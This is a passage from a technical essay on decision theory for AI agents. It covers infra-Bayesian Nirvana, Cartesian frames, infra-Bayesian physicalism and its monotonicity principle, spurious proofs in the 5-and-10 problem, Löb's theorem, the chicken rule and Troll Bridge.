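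The agent correctly goes right. The two entries of 1 are Nirvana. They come from supposing that the agent takes an action in a world where that action is impossible, not from an imaginary reward added to the model.

Appel also explains the value of 1 as the result of a contradiction. To combine two infra-Bayesian beliefs, one keeps only the distributions they share. "The agent certainly goes left" and "the agent goes right" share none, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite because no member limits it. If utilities can only range from 0 to 1, the corresponding value is 1. Appel proves that one gets exactly the update in the table by putting this contradictory belief in place of every world that conflicts with the supposed action and leaving the other worlds unchanged.

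The size of the Nirvana reward therefore depends on the utility scale. Kosoy and Appel's original construction combined an infinite reward with a scale from 0 to 1, so they had to treat Nirvana as a special kind of event with its own rules. Appel now blames this mismatch for much of the construction's clumsiness.

### How sure the model may be of the agent's choice

The conversion gives sensible results only if the third-person belief leaves the agent's choice open. Appel demonstrates this with the *cosmic ray problem*, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. Going left is again worth 0.4 and going right 0.5, but a cosmic ray may flip the agent's choice and corrupt its later decisions, in which case it gets 0. The agent is almost certain that it will go left. If it does go right, the most likely reason is a cosmic ray, so an evidential agent expects going right to turn out badly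 and goes left. Going right therefore remains improbable, and the agent never learns that it was the better choice.

An infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on how the modeller writes the problem down:

| Third-person belief | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left with probability 0.999, right because of a ray with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
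| Two distributions: certainly left with no ray, or certainly right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two distributions: the agent means to go left or means to go right, and a ray reverses it with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

In the first row, the agent makes the correct choice for a bad reason. The supposition leaves only the world with the ray, which is worth 0, so all of the 0.999 comes from worlds that the supposition rules out. The agent would value launching nuclear weapons just as highly if its model gave the launch a probability of 0.001. In the second row, going right brings the ray, so going left is correct. The third row describes the problem as most people understand it, and the agent goes right because that is worth more.

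Appel advises including, for every action, some distribution that gives it a high probability. One such distribution is enough to remove most of the reward for defying the model. A distribution that gives the action a lower probability can still determine its value if the expected payoff is low enough. If one distribution gives an action probability 1 and an expected payoff of 0.8, while another gives it probability 0.3 and an expected payoff of 0.1, the second one's total is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. Murphy uses the second because its total is lower.

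A prior over several hypotheses also helps. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.1 rules an action out, while the other hypotheses, with total weight 0.9, allow it and expect it to be worth 0. If Nirvana is worth 1, the action is worth only 0.1. Infinite Nirvana would make it infinitely valuable. Infinite Nirvana also fails in the first and third rows of the table, where every distribution gives each action a probability below one. Both actions are then worth infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

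The agent can read a model's prediction of what it will do and then go on calculating, as the contrarian in the first section did. This makes the agent an opponent with more computing power than the model, so Appel considers it appropriate for the model to treat the agent's decisions as Knightian uncertainty and assign them no probabilities.

### What a possible world records

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, only two histories are possible. The agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, or it two-boxes and gets $1,000. Supposing that the agent one-boxes contradicts the second history and leaves only the first, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. The conversion turns a list that contains no false predictions into the earlier table with Nirvana.

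The same list fails in transparent Newcomb. The good policy takes one box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Supposing this policy doesn't rule out the history in which the agent finds an empty box and takes both for $1. If each world also records the agent's whole policy, that history belongs to an agent that always takes both, so supposing the good policy rules it out. The good policy is then worth $100.

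Appel shows that the earlier classes of problem correspond to different answers to the question of what a world contains:

| Class | What a world records | How the agent makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | The policy and the history | By having that policy, which a predictor can know as a mathematical fact |
| Pseudocausal | The history only | By acting in ways that contradict bad histories |
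| Causal | A rule that gives an observation after every possible action | By causing observations |

A causal world has a rule that covers every action, so no action can contradict it. Anyone rewriting a pseudocausal problem in this form must therefore specify what happens after actions that used to produce a contradiction. Appel adds a state called Nirvana, which the agent never leaves, and gives it the highest utility, so every policy keeps the value it had before. On this account, Nirvana marks contradictions in a format that cannot otherwise express them, and Appel calls the trick, which once seemed suspicious, trivial.

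One can also convert a first-person belief into a third-person one by combining the consequences of each policy with complete uncertainty about which policy the agent has. Converting the result back gives the original first-person belief. A third-person belief stays the same when converted to first-person and back only if it already has this form. The belief in the first row of the cosmic ray table changes, because it includes a forecast of what the agent will do.

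This is a good answer to the objection that Nirvana is arbitrary, but the modeller still has to choose the utility scale and what a world records. The scale determines how strongly the agent wants to contradict its model, and the records determine whether the agent can succeed in transparent Newcomb. Appel's worlds still consist of the agent's own actions, observations and policies, and the agent never dies or loses its memory.

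### Cartesian frames and cells with no world

Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* are another way to add a first-person view to a set of possible worlds. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives one possible world for every pair (a, e). In table form, the agent's options are the rows, the environment's options are the columns, and each cell holds the resulting world. The agent can *ensure* an event if it happens in every world in some row, and *prevent* an event if it happens in no world in some row. The agent *controls* an event if it can both ensure and prevent it.

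The definition doesn't mention predictors, but applying it to Newcomb's problem shows why they cause difficulty. If the predictor is perfect and the columns are the two states of the opaque box, half of the cells have no possible world to put in them:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | No possible world |
| Agent two-boxes | No possible world | $1,000 |

A frame must have a world in every cell, including cells for outcomes that the problem rules out. The modeller could fill those cells with worlds in which the predictor is wrong, which favours two-boxing, or with Nirvana, which leads a maximin agent to one-box. Either way, the value of these added worlds decides what the agent does.

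Another possibility is to replace the two columns for the environment's options with a single column, "the predictor is right", containing $1,000,000 in the first row and $1,000 in the second. Every cell now describes a possible world, so no special outcome is needed. In this version, the agent controls what is in the box, even though the predictor filled it before the agent acted.

This works less well when the box is transparent because, as Garrabrant proves, an agent in a Cartesian frame can't both observe and control an event if the environment has at least one option. An agent can *observe* an event if, for any two of its options, it has a third that leads to the same world as the first whenever the event happens and to the same world as the second whenever it doesn't. Suppose the agent controls whether the box is full, so one option guarantees an empty box and another guarantees a full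 one. If it could also observe whether the box is full, it would have a third option that led to an empty box whenever the box was full and to a full box whenever it was empty, which is impossible.

If the frame for transparent Newcomb has the four policies as rows and a single column, the agent controls whether the box is full. By Garrabrant's definition, the agent therefore can't observe whether it is full, even though it is looking at the box. The frame still gives the right payoffs, but it no longer represents the agent as seeing the box and then choosing.

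The modeller can also do without the frame and just list what each policy leads to, as a belief function without Nirvana does. Appel's three kinds of world can be described in these terms. Causal worlds form a complete frame, with policies as rows, environments as columns and a history in every cell. If the columns are histories instead, a cell is blank when its row's policy couldn't have produced its column's history, and Nirvana fills the blanks.

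### Finding the agent inside a physical world

Kosoy and Appel go further in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) and leave the agent's actions and observations out of the description of the world. They want hypotheses that resemble theories in physics, which describe particles or fields and give no observer a special place. Besides the physics, an agent like AIXI needs *bridge rules* to translate the particles into what its camera shows, and these rules can be far more complicated than the physics.

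Bridge rules also make some absurd hypotheses look simple. Suppose a towel covers the agent's camera. If the agent describes the world in pixels, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. In terms of particles, that law is very contrived because it must single out one camera among all the objects in the universe.

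A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the universe and the outputs of programs. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about outputs it hasn't worked out. Kosoy and Appel count a program as running if the physical world would differ depending on the program's output. They calculate which programs are running by applying an operation called the *bridge transform* to the hypothesis.

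For example, suppose a lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share 0.2 of probability for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp behaved identically in both cases, the agent would have no evidence that the program was running.

The agent finds itself by looking for its own program, which takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that a hypothesis predicts the agent will see a red room if the world would differ depending on whether the program lifts its left or right hand when given a red room as input. The number of copies of the program doesn't matter. Kosoy doubts that number has a clear meaning, since a computer may calculate every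 byte twice to guard against errors, and nobody can say whether that makes one agent or two.

### Policies the agent doesn't follow

To evaluate a policy, a physicalist agent keeps the part of its belief in which its program's outputs agree with the policy, then takes the highest expected loss over that part. The belief consists of contributions, as in Gelb's model, so the parts the agent removes count as zero loss.

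Here, Nirvana takes the form of missing probability, which contributes zero loss, where loss is one minus utility. If the agent is certain that its program will go left and evaluates a policy of going right, all the probability is missing and the expected loss is zero. The first cosmic ray model gives the same result as before. Going right keeps only the 0.001 of probability in which a ray strikes, so the expected loss is 0.001, which corresponds to a utility of 0.999.

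Knightian uncertainty about the agent's outputs prevents two problems that ordinary probabilities would cause. According to a reply to a reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, most policies would lead to Nirvana, because nearly every alternative would contradict a model that makes definite predictions about the agent's future behaviour. The bridge transform would also break down, because it would treat almost every program as running.

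Kosoy and Appel require the program's output to match the policy only on a history that the agent has really lived through. This means that the universe has also run the program on every earlier part of the history, and that the program chose the actions the history contains. Without this restriction, the agent would evaluate its policies partly by what its program would do if someone ran it on false memories. The agent could then never trust its own memory, and so could never learn. With the restriction, the program's output on a history with false memories can differ from the policy without producing a contradiction. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative because they have proved little about it so far.

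Kosoy and Appel prove that the physicalist calculation agrees with the older one for a selfish agent in an ordinary causal environment. But a predictor may run the agent's program to find out what it would do, and a selfish physicalist agent counts that simulation as something that happens to it. In a pseudocausal problem such as counterfactual mugging, the agent's loss can therefore depend on a branch that exists only in Omega's simulation. Kosoy and Appel expect agents with less selfish goals to avoid this, but leave the proof for later.

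### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs run and what they output. A selfish agent cares about the inputs its own program receives. An agent that wants paperclips cares about programs that simulate a world with paperclips, and values a simulated paperclip as much as any other.

The *monotonicity principle* limits this freedom by requiring that running more programs never increase the agent's loss. A physicalist agent can therefore want a program to run, or be indifferent, but can't want it not to run.

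The principle follows from how the bridge transform treats ignorance. An agent can become certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because any description of the universe might be a coarse summary of a finer one that involves further programs. Kosoy gave Filan the example that something smaller than quantum fields could encode many suffering people without anyone knowing.

Maximin then removes the preference. Suppose an agent wants a program for a happy life to run and one for a miserable life not to:

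| Program | Loss if it runs | Loss if it doesn't | Worst case if the agent has no evidence that it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy life | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Miserable life | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lower its worst-case loss from 1 to 0 by making sure the happy program runs. For the miserable program, the worst-case loss is 1 whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that the expected loss of every policy stays the same if one raises the loss of each situation to the highest loss of any situation in which at least as much is running. An agent that starts with a forbidden preference therefore behaves as if it had a permitted one.

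It follows that no outcome is worse than a universe in which nothing runs. For a selfish agent, no outcome is worse than death. One reply to a reader illustrates this with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be at least as bad as having only the worse one, and having both must be at least as good as having only the better one. Even if the red room is a torture chamber, the agent can't prefer death to it, or prefer the green room alone to both rooms.

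Kosoy and Appel suggest a loss function for selfish agents that obeys the principle. If several copies have different experiences, only the best-off copy counts. If a copy dies early, its loss is that of the worst way its life could have continued. When Wyeth and Hutter interpret missing probability as ignorance, they also value a history that stops by its worst possible continuation.

The theory thus treats a contradiction, where no world fits the supposed policy, as the best possible outcome, and a world that exists but runs no programs as the worst. Both values come from the theory's pessimism, because Murphy can't choose a world that has been ruled out but can always choose one in which the programs the agent values don't run.

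### Can human values obey the principle?

A reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, or worse than the destruction of the universe, and wondered how the framework could then describe humans. Kosoy and Appel had already conceded that such preferences seem coherent and that people arguably have them. About a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

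They think the most plausible reply is that the principle applies only to perfect physicalists, which human beings aren't. Evolution didn't have to make people think of themselves as programs that the universe runs. To describe people, the theory might need an extra part that predicts, for example, which of several copies a person will experience being. Human preferences then don't count as evidence against the principle, but the extra part brings back some of the special treatment of the observer that physicalism was meant to remove.

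The formalism may also be wrong. One could change the bridge transform so that it runs only the programs it has to. Agents could then want a program not to run, but a more detailed description of the same world would no longer fit with the coarser one. Kosoy and Appel expect the change to damage the agent's ability to learn as well.

They also suggest that a wish to die might come from believing that an afterlife is possible. Nobody has experienced their own death, so a reasonable prior gives some probability to an afterlife. If the average afterlife is better than the worst possible life, an agent can prefer dying to that life even though it considers true death, with no afterlife, the worst outcome. This accounts for the behaviour but misdescribes many of the people concerned, because someone who is sure that death is the end can still prefer it to years of agony.

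The remaining option is to accept the principle and its consequences. One reader offered some support for this with a guess about evolution, which the reader admitted was speculative. Our ancestors had to avoid certain kinds of harm almost regardless of what else they lost, so evolution gave them an aversion to suffering that can, as a side effect, outweigh the wish to live. On this view, a mind with unlimited computing power would never prefer not to exist. Even if the guess correctly explains where the preference not to exist came from, it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken.

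Kosoy and Appel also consider what would happen if an AI learned a person's loss function and pursued the nearest version that obeys the principle. They think the result would usually be close to what the person wanted. The AI would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse, but something else must have gone badly wrong by then. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, because only the best one would count, though they see little reason for it to do so.

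This underestimates the problem, because choices can involve both kinds of disaster even when neither is certain. Suppose a person gives a good future a utility of 1, destruction 0 and a terrible future −10. One plan has a 10 per cent chance of destruction and otherwise leads to the good future, so it is worth 0.9. Another has a 5 per cent chance of the terrible future and otherwise leads to the good one, so it is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. An AI that obeys the principle in the way Kosoy and Appel propose must treat destruction as at least as bad as the terrible future. For the AI, the first plan is worth at most 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so it picks the second.

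## Actions the agent can prove it will not take

An agent that knows its own program and its environment's program can choose its action by proving theorems. For each action, it looks for a theorem of the form "if I take this action, I get a utility of u", then takes the action with the highest u. It needs no probabilities, and a predictor that contains a copy of the agent causes no special difficulty, because a theorem about what the program does applies to every copy.

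The difficulty is that, in logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that can prove it won't take the $10 note can therefore prove "if I take it, I get x" for any amount x, including $10, nothing and a million dollars.

### A valid proof that leads to the $5

Demski and Garrabrant work through this difficulty, known as the *5-and-10 problem*, with two short programs, an agent and a universe. The universe pays the agent the value of the note it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

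One would expect the agent to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its condition is false.
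5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this much from the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. With □ for "is provable", this is

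□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By assumption, P is true if it is provable, so P follows. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. The system has now proved L, so it can prove that L is provable, and P follows.

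A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency. If P is a contradiction, "if P is provable, then P" means that no contradiction is provable, and a system that proved this would also prove P.

Demski and Garrabrant call the argument for the $5 a *spurious proof*. It contains no mistake, and P is true. The agent rejects the $10 because of P, which is true only because the agent rejects the $10, so more thought doesn't help.

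*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that acts on any valid proof that some action is best. A separate program supplies the proofs, but it searches only for a proof that the worse of two actions is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so the agent takes the worse action and gets 5 instead of 10.

A designer could produce the same failure by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it gives the reward for the better action. The ordinary proof that this action yields 10 becomes longer, but the spurious proof doesn't need to include the calculation, so it stays about as short as before. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious proof before the ordinary one.

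Uncertainty does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent only 95 per cent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about the case where it does. A small chance of acting at random would keep every action possible, but Slepnev objects that in Newcomb's problem the agent and the predictor's copy of it would have to make the same random choice. If they randomised independently, the agent's random choice would be unrelated to what is in the opaque box. To make the choices match, a designer would have to tell the agent where its copies are.

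### Taking any action the agent proves it won't take

Vladimir Nesov devised a rule that blocks spurious proofs. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses it as the first of three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action, find a utility u for which the system proves "if I take this action, I get u".
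3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. The agent never has to carry it out if its formal system is *sound*, which means everything it proves is true. If the system proved that the agent wouldn't take an action, the agent would take it and make the theorem false. A sound system therefore contains no such theorem, and the agent can't dismiss an action by proving that it won't take it.

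In Newcomb's problem, the universe is a program that runs the agent once to fill the boxes and again to learn its choice. From this program alone, the proof system can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If it also proved that one-boxing yields $42, the two figures would together imply that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box, making the system unsound. A sound system therefore proves only the correct figures, and the agent one-boxes. The system itself can't prove that the agent will one-box, though someone who assumes the system is sound can predict it.

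The rule settles the value of an action about which the agent can prove everything, but its second step fails if some action has no provable utility. A reader suggested giving such actions a utility of 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the resulting choice optimal. He said such cases often arise in games between players with different payoffs, where he had no good solution.

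### The value of an impossible action

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent without the explicit rule. For each action, this agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, which it knows, and records the first one it can prove. If it can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove every utility for that action, so it records whichever one it checks first. The first utility in the order is therefore the value of a provably untaken action. In the 5-and-10 problem, with ties going to the $10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these choices:

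| First utility checked for the $5 | First utility checked for the $10 | Note the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

If the tie rule favored the $5, the agent would take the $5 in the third row but still take the $10 in the last row.

Suppose an agent starts with only a list of actions and possible utilities. Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order guarantees that the agent takes the best action. The agent must first check the highest possible utility for every action, or a symbol for infinity if there is no highest. The proof assumes that the formal system is sound and that the payoff depends only on the action. Benson-Tilsen describes this search order as analogous to Nesov's rule, since both make the agent favour any action it has proved impossible.

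The likeness to Nirvana is an inference from the definitions, since Benson-Tilsen wrote six years before Kosoy and Appel published the Nirvana trick. In both constructions, an agent that contradicts a forecast of its own action gets the highest value. Murphy therefore has no reason to choose a false forecast, and a sound formal system can't prove that the agent won't take an action. If the model is well made, the agent never receives the special value.

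The convention that the minimum over an empty set is infinite gives the same result. Suppose an agent values each action by the highest utility it can prove the action guarantees. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement is provable exactly when it is true in every *model* of the axioms (a mathematical structure that satisfies them). An action's value is therefore the lowest utility across all models in which the agent takes it. This is maximin, with models in place of environments. If the agent can prove it won't take an action, there are no such models, so the minimum is over an empty set and the action's value is infinite.

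The rule does not affect actions that are merely improbable, whereas Nirvana gives an agent some reward for any action its model considers unlikely. Benson-Tilsen considers extending the rule to probabilities by having the agent take any action that has probability zero. In one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

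### What the rule needs

A program searching for a proof generally can't determine whether it will ever find one. Slepnev therefore gives his agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever finish. The agent uses it to find out whether a proof exists.

An earlier version of the theory limited the length of the proofs instead. Slepnev objects that nothing in the universe's program determines what the limit should be. A limit doesn't avoid Löb's theorem either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

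Some simple problems need neither an oracle nor a limit. *From halting oracles to modal logic* translates the agent and the universe into formulas of provability logic, which adds a symbol for provability, □, to ordinary logic. A program can then work out what the agent would do with an oracle. This agent collects every provable statement about its actions and picks the one with the highest utility. If it could prove that it wouldn't take an action, it could also prove that the action had the best possible result, so it would take that action or one that provably did as well. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a proof that such agents choose well should also hold for agents with the explicit rule. The proof requires a sufficiently strong axiom about the consistency of the agent's logic.

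Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) asks more generally when agents preserve their own properties over time. It notes that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for earlier work on agents that must prove their actions good, and studies agents that maximise expected utility instead.

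### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, an essay by Demski that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the rule itself makes the agent choose badly. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent.

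The agent takes the action with the highest provable utility, so it is safe from the spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem. But it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. By its program, the agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that the agent crosses, so it proves that −10 equals 10 or 0. It is therefore inconsistent.
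4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, "crossing yields −10" is provable, so the agent stays.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the bridge was safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would have destroyed it. The agent crosses only in models where Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and it gets −10 in all of them. Demski doesn't fault the decision to stay, because an agent that relies on proof can't prove its own logic consistent and so can't prove the bridge safe.

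*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a similar case that helps show where the reasoning goes wrong. One action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the second action only if it can prove that the action yields 10. If we assume that the agent takes it, we can infer that the search for a proof succeeded, and from that conclude that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This inference runs from effect to cause, because the search determines the action. In a causal model, we would cut the link from the search to the action and follow only the action's effects, but nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts.

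#### When the agent can weigh the risk

The result is harder to defend for an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain of whatever it can prove. If it gives an action probability zero, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero.

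Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. If the agent crosses anyway, it can't be doing so for the expected utility, so it must be crossing because of the zero. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent is certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays. An agent that instead gave its logic a 1 per cent chance of being inconsistent would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski's agent considers the explosion certain, so it would stay even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

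Experience may not correct the error. If the agent explores at random, the troll can count exploration as a bad reason for crossing too, and the proof still works. Demski reports that one kind of learning agent, which gradually improves its beliefs about mathematics, may cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing.

An agent that learns from rewards without reasoning logically can keep crossing the bridge if it starts out expecting a good enough result. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later essay by Demski, therefore distinguishes problems that depend on an agent's starting beliefs from the real Troll Bridge, where an agent that respects logic cannot cross. An agent could cross by following its logic less strictly, but Demski considers this unprincipled because improving the agent's beliefs could then make its decisions worse.

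Some readers think the logical agent reasons correctly. They argue that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good. To prove that, it would have to prove its own logic consistent, which it could do only if its logic were inconsistent. Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queens and that a poor player would bungle the rest. The player shouldn't reject the move for that reason. Demski later conceded that a foolish-looking move can be evidence that more mistakes will follow, but not if those expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks foolish.

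Another reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is right only for an observer. Someone who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent is still deciding and should consider only what crossing would cause. This seems the best diagnosis, although it doesn't explain how to tell effects from other logical consequences. Demski thinks that without a way to do this, agents that reason logically face a dilemma. They need Nesov's rule to avoid spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but every version of Troll Bridge exploits some form of that rule.

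### Both problems in infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Appel consider the 5-and-10 problem trivial for their agent. It has a hypothesis that gives the result of each policy, so it compares 10 with 5 instead of trying to prove which note it will take. They admit this is cheating in a sense, because the agent starts with the correct hypothesis.

If the agent instead relies on a third-person belief that it will certainly take the $5, it gives the other note the highest value, even if that note is only $1. An agent with Nesov's rule would also take that note if its formal system wrongly proved that it would take the $5.

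For Troll Bridge, Kosoy and Appel again use forced exploration, in which a random device occasionally reverses the agent's intention. An agent that intends to cross usually crosses safely and sometimes stays on the shore, while one that intends to stay sometimes ends up on the bridge and gets blown up. If the device reverses 1 per cent of intentions, intending to cross has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and intending to stay has an expected value of 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1, so the agent chooses to cross.

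In this version, the troll responds to the agent's intention, which can be determined from the model, instead of to a fact about logic. If the troll still responds to an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic, the agent's choice depends on how the designer represents that possibility. If the designer gives the inconsistency a probability of 1 per cent, crossing is worth 9.8 and the agent crosses. If the designer treats it as Knightian uncertainty, Murphy makes Peano arithmetic inconsistent, so crossing is worth −10 and the agent stays.
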